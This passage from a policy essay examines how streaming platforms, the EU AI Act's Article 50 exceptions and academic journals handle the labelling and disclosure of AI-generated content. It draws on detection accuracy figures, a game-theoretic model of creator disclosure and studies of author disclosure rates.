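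Listening is clearly no substitute for labeling AI music. In a blind test that Deezer commissioned in 2025, with two AI songs and one real one, 97% of people couldn't tell which was which. If that means they failed to classify all three correctly, they did worse than random guessing, which would get all three right one time in eight. However, the AI songs may have been chosen to sound convincing.

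Deezer's detector recognises music from the most widely used generators, such as Suno and Udio, and Wendel writes that it has become better at catching others. Three of the company's researchers, Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin, reported an accuracy of 99.8% in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (2025), but warned that a detector can do much worse on altered audio or on a generator it wasn't trained on. If Deezer receives 90,000 AI tracks and about as many others in a day, a detector with 99.8% accuracy would wrongly label some 180 human tracks and miss 180 AI ones. A wrong label could reduce the income of a musician who depends on recommendations.

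Apple Music first relied on declarations from record labels and distributors, who could use tags introduced in March 2026 to disclose AI in a track, a composition, artwork or a video. In a critical blog post, *Apple’s New AI Transparency Tags Could Make the Situation Worse*, Anthony (2026) pointed out that Apple would take a missing tag to mean that no AI was used, even though nobody had claimed this. Apple also left content providers to decide what counted as AI-generated.

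On 20 August Apple told the industry that the tags were now compulsory wherever AI had created "a material portion" of the content, and that listeners would see a "Made With AI" label later in the year (Alston (2026), *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks*). *À son tour, Apple Music durcit le ton* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Apple also has a tool for checking the declarations. Apple would struggle to do without one, because voluntary tags would have been a poor basis for its estimate that fully AI-generated music makes up more than a third of its monthly uploads and less than 0.5% of listening.

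Spotify's "AI Persona" label is for artist profiles whose identity, including a name and pictures, appears to be a photorealistic AI-generated person. Artists have been able to declare this themselves since August 2026, and Spotify planned to start badging such profiles in mid-September and leave them out of recommendations by default. Its staff also review profiles that reach certain audience sizes, and artists can appeal a badge they think is wrong. Carman (2026), in *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they’re humans or AI*, gives the example of the Velvet Sundown, a fake band whose creators circulated AI-generated photos of its imaginary members.

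The badge therefore doesn't depend on how the music was made. A real singer whose songs all come from a generator is not an AI Persona. Under Spotify's wording, an anonymous project with a drawing of a lighthouse as its profile picture doesn't seem to be one either. The creators of a band like the Velvet Sundown could lawfully avoid the badge by replacing the photos without changing the songs. Spotify has a separate label for songs, "AI Credits", which artists fill in voluntarily. Spotify receives tens of thousands of these credits a day, but that number alone doesn't show what share of AI use artists disclose.

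In December 2026, a leaked report from a major record company found AI-generated tracks with millions of plays that carried no AI label (Houghton, 2026, *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers*). The unlabelled artists included well-known AI acts such as Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue, and the platforms included Spotify, Apple Music, YouTube, Tidal and Deezer (Lee, 2026, *Music streaming platforms failed to label AI-generated songs, leaked report shows*). Record companies compete with AI music and have an interest in such findings. Some of the gaps may have innocent explanations, since Apple had promised its visible label only for later in the year. But Deezer had been labelling AI music for eighteen months, so its detector probably missed some popular tracks or classed them as less than fully AI-generated.

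Of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In an Ipsos survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none (Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). These figures come from different groups of people, and the comparison is partly an advertisement, because Deezer sells its detector to other companies. It still suggests that plenty of AI music reaches listeners who don't know it is AI-generated.

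### When a duty to disclose pays

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models AI disclosure as a game between a platform, its creators and their audience. The platform moves first and either requires creators to disclose AI use or relies on its detector alone. Each creator then makes one piece of content, by hand or with AI, and the audience decides how much attention to give it.

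Handmade content has a quality of 1 and costs c to make. AI content has quality v, which may be higher or lower than 1, and costs δc, where δ is a fraction. The platform keeps a share r of the revenue, and its detector is right with probability β. The audience values content labeled as AI at only a fraction f of its quality. This fraction varies by creator and is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For example, f might be 0.9 for a maker of background music and close to 0 for a war reporter.

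If the platform requires disclosure and catches someone concealing AI use, the audience applies a further discount k and the platform imposes a penalty F. (Wu and colleagues call the penalty p, the letter used earlier for the chance of detection.) A creator then has three options, with these payoffs:

- **Work by hand:** (1 − r) − c
- **Use AI and disclose it:** (1 − r)fv − δc
- **Use AI and conceal it:** (1 − r)[(1 − β)v + β(fkv − F)] − δc

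The last line is a fuller form of the condition G > c + pF. A creator who conceals AI use receives the full value if the detector misses it, and a discounted value minus a penalty if the detector catches it. Without a disclosure duty, a creator who uses AI faces the same gamble, but k and F drop out, so detection leads only to a label.

Creators whose audiences are most hostile to AI work by hand, and those whose audiences tolerate it use AI and disclose it. Any creators who conceal their use of AI have audiences in between, where a label would hurt the creator but AI is still worth using.

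The table applies the paper's formulas to two levels of AI quality. It uses the values from the paper's illustrations (r = 0.3, c = 0.5, β = 0.6, k = 0.8) and assumes that AI halves the cost of production (δ = 0.5). In each case the platform sets the penalty that earns it the most.

| | AI as good as human work (v = 1), no duty | v = 1, duty | AI 50% better (v = 1.5), no duty | v = 1.5, duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
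| Creators using AI | 60% | 36% | 95% | 68% |
| Creators concealing it | no duty to breach | 0% | no duty to breach | 21% |
| Platform's profit | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.320 | 0.315 |
| Creators' total profit | 0.274 | 0.245 | 0.486 | 0.377 |

When AI work is only as good as human work, the duty raises the platform's profit by about 5% and cuts the creators' profit by 11%. Some creators had been using AI to save money even though their audiences disliked it. The platform shares their revenue but not their savings, so it gains when they go back to working by hand.

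When AI content is 50% better, the disclosure duty loses the platform money, because it drives away good content and puts a discount on much of the rest. If the platform imposes the duty anyway, its best penalty is 0.31, which leaves a fifth of creators concealing their AI use. A penalty of 0.44 would stop all concealment, but the platform would do worse because more creators would stop using AI. When the quality is higher still, the best penalty is zero, so nobody enforces the duty. Wu and colleagues conclude that a duty suits the platform only when the quality of AI content and its cost advantage are both moderate.

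They also find that once AI content is valuable enough, a more accurate detector lowers the platform's profit under a disclosure duty, because it leads people to discount more content they would otherwise have enjoyed. Such a platform has a financial reason to let its detector fall behind. This incentive may not apply to Deezer, which uses detection to attract subscribers and sells the technology, but it is a reason for caution when a platform enforces its own disclosure rule.

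The claim that creators always lose in total follows directly from the model's assumptions. The duty leaves the payoff for handmade work unchanged, and neither way of using AI can have a higher payoff than AI use had without the duty. No creator can gain, so the total can only fall. In reality, a musician who works by hand might well benefit if labels steered listeners and royalties towards human music, as many supporters of labelling hope. The model can't be used to test this because it leaves out competition for listeners.

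Some of the income creators lose was also earned because the audience didn't know the content was AI-made. In the version without a duty, listeners value undetected AI content at its full quality, although they would value it less if they knew its origin. Whether losing that income counts as harm depends on whether this discount is a prejudice or a reasonable preference. Surveys suggest the discount is at least widespread. In the Ipsos survey, 41% of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated music. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes research in which listeners' interest in AI music fell over six months, although about a third of them were indifferent.

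The assumption that fits the evidence worst is that when the detector wrongly flags human creators, they appeal, the platform always clears them, and they lose nothing. But Pete Souza and the other photographers had to complain in public, and Meta took until July to change a label it had introduced in May.

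## The European Union's exceptions for editing and human review

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act applies broadly, and can cover content even when a person made much of it. But its exceptions exempt much of this content. Most of them depend on how much the software changed, how seriously somebody checked the result, or how the audience will interpret it. So even if a watermark shows that a chatbot drafted an article, the publisher may not have to tell its readers.

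Providers do not have to mark their system's output if the system only does standard editing or does not substantially alter what the user gave it. Other exceptions apply to the visible labels required of deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use AI systems. A deployer can leave the label off a text if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. For a deepfake in an evidently artistic or satirical work, the deployer can use a more discreet label.

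The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give examples on both sides of each line. These are some of them:

| Exception | Qualifies | Does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Standard editing and alterations that are not substantial (no mark) | Correcting grammar, translating a text, removing red-eye, blurring faces, colouring a black-and-white film | Summarising a text, paraphrasing that changes its meaning, replacing a face, cloning a voice |
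| Human review with editorial responsibility (no label) | A newspaper article altered by AI, under the editor-in-chief's control | Articles that a second AI system edited and a person checked only for grammar |
| Evidently artistic, satirical or similar deepfakes (discreet label) | A film with a digitally de-aged actor, a picture mocking a politician's decisions | A synthetic influencer testing a sponsored product, realistic Holocaust scenes on social media |

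The EU's Court of Justice could still draw these lines differently, since only it can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

### Small edits

Standard editing means preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new. It covers small changes to grammar, readability, format and technical quality, but an edit no longer qualifies once it materially affects the content's "meaning, style or intent". The exception for alterations that are not substantial uses much the same factors and requires case-by-case assessment. The Commission gives a single list of examples for both exceptions, so the difference between them probably rarely matters.

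These exceptions are better for photographers than Meta's first label was. An AI tool does not have to mark a picture when it removes dust spots left by a dirty lens, but it does when it removes a person and the removal changes the picture's meaning and substance. Erasing a stranger behind a bride would probably not change the meaning, but erasing an official beside a minister would.

The rules for text are harder to apply when someone asks a chatbot to improve a rough page. Minor stylistic polishing needs no mark. Under the examples, paraphrasing needs one if it changes "style, structure and meaning", but the general definition covers changes to meaning, style *or* intent. If a chatbot makes a stiff paragraph lively and changes only the style, the result seems to need a mark under the definition but perhaps not under the example.

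Rules with different purposes treat AI translation differently. The U.S. Copyright Office would probably refuse to register an AI translation, because the wording came from software. The Commission treats AI translation as standard editing, presumably because the message is still the original author's. Yet when discussing the publisher's label, the Commission lists a human-reviewed AI-supported translation as exempt. This suggests that an unreviewed translation of a news article may need a visible label even though the translation software's provider had no duty to mark it.

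Users have limited scope to exploit the editing exceptions because providers have to build the marking into their systems. If a chatbot both polishes and rewrites text, its provider has to distinguish the two, and many providers may find it simpler to mark everything. The exceptions leave a gap because they depend on what a system did to its input, and this "existing content" can itself be synthetic. If someone pastes a chatbot's draft into a separate grammar checker, the checker does not have to mark the result. The chatbot's own watermark should survive light correction, so the gap matters mainly when the first draft had no watermark.

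### Films, satire and talking mice

Artistic, creative, satirical, fictional and similar works still need a label, but the exception changes where it can go. Under the European Commission's Code of Practice, a film can carry the label in its credits, and a gallery can print it on a leaflet or an entrance ticket. The Code also requires the label to reach people by the time they first see the deepfake, and end credits seem to come too late for that.

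The work's nature must be evident to its audience, and the Commission interprets this strictly, so anything ambiguous needs the ordinary label. If a deepfake is both informative and creative, the informative side prevails, so a broadcaster could not call a realistic fake news clip "satire" and move the notice to the credits. The evidence for whether a work's nature is clear includes its style, where it appears and what the audience expects there.

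Advertisers can avoid the visible label more simply, by making something that isn't a deepfake. A deepfake must resemble something that exists or plausibly could, and it must falsely appear authentic or truthful. In the Commission's examples, an AI-generated picture that makes a product look better than the real one is a deepfake, but an advertisement in which mice argue about cheese is not. A cheese company that switches from invented customers to talking mice has changed its advertisement because of the rule, as Japanese carmakers changed their cars. Here, though, the change serves the rule's purpose, because viewers won't mistake the mice for satisfied customers.

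### Review that engages with the text

Publishers of text have more to gain, because their exception removes the visible label altogether. The labeling duty covers text that aims to inform a broad public on subjects such as politics, public health, consumer safety and science. For example, it covers a lifestyle website's article comparing diets for people with a particular disease if AI altered parts of the text. It does not cover fantasy novels, or product descriptions that make no claims about matters such as health or safety.

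The Act exempts a text if it has gone through "human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A publisher could read those words generously and have somebody click "approve". The guidelines try to prevent this in several ways:

- **Substance:** a reviewer with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the content, and must at least check the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and exercises that power in practice.
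- **Superficial checks:** correcting the spelling is not enough, nor is automated review, a written policy on its own or an editor's cursory approval.
- **A responsible party:** someone must hold ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The public must be able to find out who this is and how to contact them.
- **Later changes:** if AI makes a substantive change after an editor has signed off, the exception no longer applies.

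The writer of the drinking water article could meet these conditions by checking the chatbot's claims and taking responsibility for publishing the piece, without rewriting a third of it. An expert who verifies every statement has reviewed the text even if they change nothing. Reworking every sentence for style doesn't count as review if the stylist doesn't check the facts. Under American copyright law, by contrast, creative rewriting can earn protection but fact-checking does not.

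The order of work matters because of the condition on later changes. Suppose a news site's editor approves an AI draft, and another AI tool then rewrites it for readers on phones. The site must label the new version or have someone review it again. If the site runs the tool before the editor reads the draft, it can publish the same words without a label. Changing the order takes almost no effort, and it is a desirable response to the rule because the editor then sees what readers will see.

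A court might not uphold the requirement to check facts, because it comes from the guidelines and the Act itself mentions only "a process of human review or editorial control". A publisher facing a fine could argue that reading a text for tone and obvious mistakes counts as review. The Commission could answer that if a glance were enough to qualify for the exception, it would defeat a duty meant to reduce deception.

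News organisations already subject to editorial standards and media regulation can rely on their existing procedures, and the Commission adds that its account of human review is "without prejudice" to them. This avoids imposing a second set of procedures on newspapers that already check their copy. It is less clear how this applies to a newsroom whose established procedure is only a quick read by an editor.

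### What would prove that a review took place

The first draft of the Code, from December 2025, would have required publishers relying on the exception to keep logs identifying the human reviewer and the date of approval, according to the law firm Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025). Creatives Unite's *The EU is drafting rules to identify AI-generated content* adds that they would have had to record the review measures and a reference to the final approved version. Without these documents, they would have had to label the text.

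Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the second draft, from March 2026, dropped these logs. Under the final Code, signatories without established media procedures should have a policy that names the person or organisation responsible and describes their review measures and staff. They need not document individual reviews, though they may record more.

A log could have shown an inspector that one person approved 200 articles in a single day. It would not have proved that a reviewer engaged with an article, since software can enter a name and a date as soon as someone clicks a button. Dropping the log spared small publishers some paperwork and may have eased worries about officials examining newsrooms' work. Under the Code, the rules must not affect editorial independence or the protection of sources. But without a log, a signatory can follow the Code and still have no evidence that anyone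 read a particular article.

Better evidence would be notes of the sources a reviewer consulted, queries sent back to the writer and earlier versions of the text. Comparing versions can't always show whether a review took place, because a careful reviewer may leave an accurate draft unchanged. The law firm William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* concludes that organisations will need documented editorial workflows. These show how a publisher intends to review its articles, but an inspector would still have to check whether the publisher follows them.

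The required description of staff may help an inspector check claims of human review without reading any drafts. If a site publishes 200 AI-drafted articles a day and its policy mentions one full-time editor, an eight-hour day gives that editor 2.4 minutes per article.

National market surveillance authorities, the bodies that supervise product rules, will do most of the inspecting. They can act on their own initiative or after a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation. They will mainly check whether signatories of the Code have done what it requires. Other publishers must show that their own methods are adequate, and the European Commission warns in its guidance on the Code that different authorities will assess this individually. These publishers can also expect more requests for information, which gives a site with weak procedures a reason to sign and write a good policy.

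### Two hundred health articles a day

A hypothetical small publisher uses a chatbot to draft 200 health articles a day (all figures here are illustrative). Staff cost €30 an hour, and a real review takes 20 minutes. A visible AI label drives away some readers, which costs the publisher €3 per article in lost advertising.

| Choice | Staff time per day | Staff cost per day | Lost advertising per day | Total per day |
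|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label every article | Almost none | Almost none | €600 | €600 |
| Review every article for 20 minutes | 67 hours | €2,000 | None | €2,000 |
| Approve every article after one minute | 3.3 hours | €100 | None | €100 |

The law lets the publisher either label the articles or review them properly. Approving a health article in one minute is the kind of cursory check the guidelines reject, since one minute is too short to read most articles. But such quick approval is by far the cheapest option if nobody verifies the publisher's reviews.

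Of the two lawful choices, labelling is better for the publisher unless a label costs more than €10 per article, the price of a review. A label's cost will vary by article, so the publisher might review the 20 articles with the most readers and label the other 180. The reviews would take under seven hours, and the exception would work well because human attention would go to the pages that most people read. But €30 an hour may be too little for a reviewer with relevant medical knowledge, and 20 minutes may be too short for an article with a dozen claims about drug interactions. Higher review costs would make honest publishers label more, but would not change the cost of a token approval.

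The maximum fine depends heavily on the publisher's size. For a small or medium-sized company, it is €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, *whichever is lower*. If this publisher's turnover is €5 million, it can be fined at most €150,000. One-minute approvals would save it about €182,500 a year compared with labelling everything (€500 a day for 365 days). Under the condition G > c + pF, these approvals are profitable even if the publisher is certain to receive the maximum fine once a year.

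If a large media group owned the same site, the maximum fine would be the *higher* of the two amounts, so at least €15 million. A yearly chance of about 1.2% of that fine would be enough to remove the incentive. Actual fines may be far below the maximum, and authorities have to consider a small company's economic viability. But the calculation leaves out repeated fines, legal costs and the damage to a health site's reputation if readers learn that nobody checked its advice.

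The publisher could also try to avoid being the deployer. The Commission's guidelines say that a company which merely commissions an advertisement, without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI, is not a deployer. A publisher that bought finished health articles from an outside agency might argue that the same reasoning applies and that the agency has the labelling duty. It could not argue this about freelancers who operate the AI system on its behalf and under its control. Stephenson Harwood advises companies to review their contracts with agencies, journalists and distributors so that the duty falls on whoever makes the decisions. This is sensible, but a contract can also move the duty to a company with a much smaller maximum fine.

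### Origin or accountability

There is a good case for letting reviewed text go unlabelled. Someone reading about the side effects of a medicine probably cares more about whether a competent person checked the page than about who wrote the first draft. A label is not meant to show this. According to the Code, it informs people of the content's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness, and a careless article by a human writer needs no label. The exception also gives publishers a reason to pay for checking and gives injured or angry readers someone to hold responsible.

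But the Commission also justifies the labels by arguing that knowing about AI origin helps people make informed decisions. Some readers may want that information for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as wanting to support human journalists. Under the exception, they lose the information the labels were meant to provide, and this may be true for most AI-drafted news if newsrooms review their copy. The machine-readable mark is little help, because the Code allows providers to restrict their text detection tools to verified experts.

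The accountability argument would be stronger if the responsible party were easier to find. A publisher may name that party in its website's terms and conditions, but in the same guidelines the Commission rejects terms of use as a place for an AI label because users often do not read them. A reader who finds no label on a health article therefore cannot easily tell whether a person wrote it, AI wrote it and a person reviewed it, or the publisher ignored the law.

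Allowing reviewed AI text to circulate is defensible, particularly for health information, where accuracy matters more than whether a chatbot or a journalist wrote the article. The harder problem is that reviewed and unreviewed articles look the same. A short note such as "drafted with AI and checked by a pharmacist", with the pharmacist's name, would tell readers both that AI was used and who checked the text. Publishers are free to add one, but those who fear that an "AI" icon would drive readers away have little reason to.

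### The first four months

Businesses quickly noticed the value of the exceptions. The day after the duty began, Montti (2026), in *EU Commission Article 50 AI Transparency Law Has Four Exemptions*, told search marketers that the law gave publishers four ways to qualify for an exemption from labels. Three weeks later, Proofed's *Your EU AI Content Needs Human Review* (2026) described human review as "a way around" the label. Proofed has a commercial interest in the idea, but it also warned that the AI editing checklists many teams use would not meet the standard. Such marketing shows that companies see human review as a way to avoid the label, but not that any of them fake it. A publisher that buys a thorough review is using the exception as intended.

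By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the Code, up from about 190 at the end of July, according to the European Commission. Of these, 219 had signed the section for deployers, including Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and several news sites, among them Delfi, 15min and Lrytas in Lithuania and Dimokratia.gr in Greece. The signatories are a small share of the organisations that publish in Europe, but publishers can comply without signing, so the low count is not evidence of evasion. A signature also does not show how carefully anyone reviews an article.

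No complaint, investigation or fine over an unlabelled text seems to have become public by early December. Coverage such as Euronews' *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU* (2026) dealt with the start of the duty. Authorities may have received complaints that they have not announced, and four months is a short time for a new regulator to finish a case. Complaints about text will also be difficult to make, because a reader outside the company sees only an article without a label and will usually have to rely on signs that nobody checked it, such as a reference to a medical study that does not exist.

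## Disclosure of AI writing in academic papers

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a European publisher's unlabelled article breaks the rules. Academic publishing offers better evidence, because most leading journals tell authors to disclose AI writing, and researchers can search millions of papers for signs of AI in the prose and compare them with what authors declare. In most fields the signs are far more common than the declarations, but dishonesty can explain only part of the gap.

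### What journals ask for

During 2023 most publishers moved towards a policy that a chatbot cannot be an author, but authors may use one if they tell readers. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) reports that publishers commonly exempt copy-editing and require disclosure only when AI generates text, though some ask authors to disclose any use.

If the article about the town's drinking water were a journal paper, its writer would have to disclose that the chatbot wrote the 1,500-word draft. If she had written the draft herself and asked the chatbot only to tidy the style, many journals would not expect her to mention its help.

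Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, notes that many journals require disclosure when AI helps to "create, review, revise, or edit" a manuscript, but not when it checks grammar and spelling. This exemption depends on what the AI did, which authors judge for themselves. A chatbot asked to fix the grammar of a clumsy paragraph may well revise it too. Glynn, a critic of such policies whom Bradford quotes in *The Scientist*, wants publishers to stop exempting "light editing" because it has no clear boundary.

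A few journals have avoided the problem. The *Annals of Mathematics* doesn't consider papers generated with AI, while the *Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions* doesn't ask about AI use, because its editorial office can't screen for it consistently.

### Five million papers and 76 disclosures

The largest study of these policies, *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing* (He and Bu, 2026), covers 5,114 highly cited journals. In January 2025, 3,556 of them required authors to disclose AI use, 1,529 had no identifiable policy, 27 banned AI writing and two allowed it without disclosure. By October, nearly 800 more required disclosure.

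He and Bu then estimated AI use in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers that these journals published between January 2021 and June 2025. Their method, which comes from Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, doesn't judge individual papers. It treats a large group of abstracts as a mixture of human and AI writing and estimates the proportions from the adjectives. If a word w has frequency H(w) in human text and A(w) in AI text, its expected frequency in the group is

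P(w) = (1 − α)H(w) + αA(w),

where α is the AI share. Suppose "pivotal" appears in 1% of human abstracts and 11% of AI abstracts. If it appears in 3% of the group, α is 20%, because 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11% = 3%. The real calculation uses all the adjectives together and picks the α that makes the observed counts most likely.

The estimated share rose sharply from 2023, and the rise was similar in journals with and without a policy. The average monthly increase, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.042 with a policy and 0.059 without one. A difference of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.72).

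This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Nearly all the policies permit AI and ask only for disclosure, so there was little reason to expect them to reduce AI use. He and Bu also didn't know when each journal adopted its policy. A journal that introduced one in late 2024 counts as having had it throughout, which would hide part of any effect.

In their second test, He and Bu searched the full text of 164,579 papers for statements that the authors had used AI to help with the writing. Of the 75,172 papers published since 2023, 76 (about 0.1%) had such a statement. Two-thirds of those 76 were in journals with AI policies. About 70% of all the journals had a policy, so this is roughly the share one would expect if policies made no difference, assuming the sampled papers were spread evenly across journals.

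The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later. By then, according to He and Bu's calculations, about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it.

### Why the ratio is probably too high

The ratio of 40 to 1 implies that about 17% of papers showed signs of AI (40 × 0.43%). Some of those papers had nothing to disclose, because many policies exempt polishing and word patterns can't distinguish a chatbot's draft from a human draft that a chatbot polished. Nobody knows what share of the AI use was exempt, but if it was three-quarters, only about 4% of papers needed a disclosure and the ratio falls to 10 to 1.

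The 17% could be too high or too low. He and Bu warn that their method may mistake formulaic technical prose, or the English of non-native speakers, for AI writing. Authors can also remove the telltale words. Gray describes how several of these words suddenly changed in frequency after researchers publicised them in March and April 2024, while less famous markers kept becoming more common. Some authors may have deleted the words to hide their use of AI, and others because they had read that the words were bad style.

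For his own estimate, Gray avoided the publicised words and counted papers containing at least two of eight others, such as "crucial" and "additionally". He compared the total for 2024 with what the fastest growth of earlier years would have produced. The surplus was about 731,000 papers, or 12% of the year's output. The same test on "red", "blue" and "yellow" found almost no surplus. This supports the view that AI use is widespread, but it can't show how authors used AI.

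The count of disclosures also has problems. He and Bu searched the published text, so they would have missed disclosures made only in a cover letter or on a submission form. Publishers blocked many downloads, and two-thirds of the papers He and Bu obtained came from journals where more than three-quarters of articles were free to read. The 0.43% figure is based on at most about 20 papers, because the sample included only 4,513 from 2025.

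Studies of fewer journals have found higher disclosure rates. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* counted 51 statements in 2,046 articles, or 2.5%. *Lexical Diffusion* found statements in 28 of 633 articles (4.4%) in one ophthalmology journal between January 2024 and May 2026. The studies cover different fields and dates, but an automated search of many thousands of papers may also miss statements that a narrower study would catch.

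If the true disclosure rate in early 2025 had been 4.4%, the ratio of papers that used AI to disclosures would have been about 4 to 1. If three-quarters of the AI use was also exempt, there would have been roughly as many disclosures as papers that needed one. Both assumptions are generous, and even equal numbers wouldn't show that the right authors disclosed. But we can't learn much from the number of AI disclosures, or of copyright disclaimers, unless we know how many works needed one.

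### Two conferences where disclosure was common

Computer scientists disclose far more often. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) examined two large conferences, ICLR 2026 on machine learning and EMNLP 2025 on language processing. It found disclosures in 64% of papers submitted to ICLR (12,577 of 19,525) and 40% of papers accepted at EMNLP (1,290 of 3,216). A language model extracted the statements, and its results matched those of human readers on a test set of 100 papers.

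Most authors disclosed a minor use of AI. Of the ICLR disclosures, 96.5% mentioned editing the paper and 16.1% mentioned writing or editing code, while only 2.1% mentioned generating synthetic data. Almost half also listed things the authors had *not* used AI for.

The same statement appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions that did not share authors. According to the statement, a language model had helped with "sentence rephrasing, grammar checking" and the flow of the text but had played no part in the research, and the authors took full responsibility. An AI detector classified the statement as AI-generated.

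Mohapatra and Pruthi worry that such disclosures are performative, written to satisfy the rule and not to inform anyone. The 95 copies are less than 1% of the ICLR disclosures, and the statement could be true of every paper that carried it, since most authors report using AI to polish their writing. But a reader can learn very little from a statement that would be the same however the authors had used AI.

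In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed 73,922 answers on EMNLP's checklist, which covers ethics and reproducibility as well as AI use. In 6% of checklists, the answer to a main question contradicted the answer to one of its follow-up questions, which is another sign of haste.

### Whether a question on the form explains the difference

Both conferences asked every author whether they had used AI. ICLR's 2026 policy required authors to disclose "any use" of a language model, both in the paper and on the submission form, and allowed the conference to reject papers that broke the rule. EMNLP used a checklist from ACL Rolling Review, which handles its submissions. On it, authors had to state whether they had used AI assistants such as ChatGPT or Copilot for the research, code or text. Those who had used them also had to say where the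 paper described this, explain it on the form, or justify leaving it out. In 2025 EMNLP began publishing the completed checklists with accepted papers, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025).

Most of the journals in He and Bu's study instead told authors to put a statement in the methods section or the acknowledgements. An author who never read that page of the instructions would not have known to do this. A direct question on the form removes this excuse, which might explain the higher rates.

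Medical journals have tried the same thing, with much less success. BMJ Group made disclosure compulsory in April 2024. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, JAMA, 2026) covers 25,114 manuscripts submitted to 49 of the group's journals. An earlier abstract by AlFayyad and colleagues reports that researchers disclosed AI use in 1,431 manuscripts, or 5.7%, between April and November 2024. In 87% of those, they said they had used it to improve their writing.

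The JAMA Network's journals have asked authors about AI use since 2023. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues found that authors declared AI use in 2,257 of 82,829 manuscripts (2.7%).

| Where | How authors disclosed | What the researchers counted | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journals studied by He and Bu | Usually a statement in the paper | Published papers, 2023 to early 2025 | 0.1% |
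| 13 JAMA Network journals | Question at submission | Manuscripts, September 2023 to May 2025 | 2.7% |
| 49 BMJ Group journals | Compulsory question at submission | Manuscripts, April to November 2024 | 5.7% |
| EMNLP 2025 | Checklist question or statement in the paper | Accepted papers | 40% |
| ICLR 2026 | Form and statement in the paper | All submissions | 64% |

A question on the form may therefore help explain why the medical journals' rates are higher than He and Bu's, though the studies also counted different things. It can't explain why ICLR's rate is eleven times BMJ Group's. Computer scientists probably use AI more and have fewer reservations about saying so. ICLR's authors were also writing later, under a rule that didn't exempt editing. ICLR submissions are public, so authors could read the disclosures in earlier papers and copy their format.

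A better test would compare one publisher's disclosure rates before and after it adds a question about AI use. JMIR Publications, which publishes medical journals, switched to a dedicated question at submission in October 2026 and publishes the answers. If its disclosure rate jumps within a few months, the new question will be the most likely reason.

Disclosure rates in medicine are rising even without a change in the disclosure form. At the JAMA Network, the share of manuscripts declaring AI use rose from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025, and *Author AI Disclosure*, a repost of a later reply by the researchers, puts it at up to 6%. Gray searched Web of Science for papers that acknowledge AI help and found 4,647 in August 2025, up from 1,221 in the same search a year earlier. Authors who use AI may have become more willing to disclose it, or more authors may be using AI while the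 same proportion of them disclose it.

It is harder to say how many of the BMJ authors should have disclosed. In surveys, between 28% and 76% of researchers say they use AI in their research, but those figures count anyone who has ever done so, while the form covers only one manuscript. The submitting author may also not know whether the others used AI, since these papers had almost nine authors on average. Each additional author should make it more likely that somebody used a chatbot, yet the odds of disclosure fell by about 1% per author.

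### What disclosure costs an author

Authors have some reason to fear disclosing AI use. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann argue that disclosure erodes trust in the person who makes it, and He and Bu cite the article when they suggest that authors may worry about their reputations.

*When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Niszczota and Conway asked 402 members of the American public to judge a scientist who delegated part of a research project to either a PhD student or a language model. Participants found delegating to the model less morally acceptable, trusted the scientist who did so less to run future projects, and expected the results to be less accurate.

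These participants weren't reviewers or editors, and nobody told them whether the scientist had checked the model's work. The comparison was also between a machine and a trained person, whereas an author deciding whether to mention a chatbot is choosing between admitting to AI help and saying nothing.

Mohapatra and Pruthi report a more encouraging experiment by Akpinar and colleagues (2026), in which people read research abstracts with different disclosures. Readers rated abstracts written by a person and edited by AI highest for clarity, and those written entirely by AI lowest for quality and trust. When an abstract had no disclosure, readers speculated about who had written it and found the text less trustworthy.

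The two experiments are compatible if the penalty depends on what an author admits. Saying that AI polished the English seems to do little harm and may even help, while saying that AI wrote the text brings a large penalty. The model of platform disclosure discussed earlier applies one discount to anything labeled as AI. If the discount instead grows with AI's contribution, authors have a motive to describe AI-generated text as AI-edited.

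Disclosure has other drawbacks that don't depend on whether readers disapprove of AI. Mohapatra and Pruthi note that an author who discloses AI translation may reveal that English is not their first language, which could expose the paper to bias. They suggest hiding such disclosures from reviewers until after the decision. Matsubara adds that authors don't know how journals treat a disclosure, and may fear that reviewers will score a manuscript lower once they learn that AI polished it.

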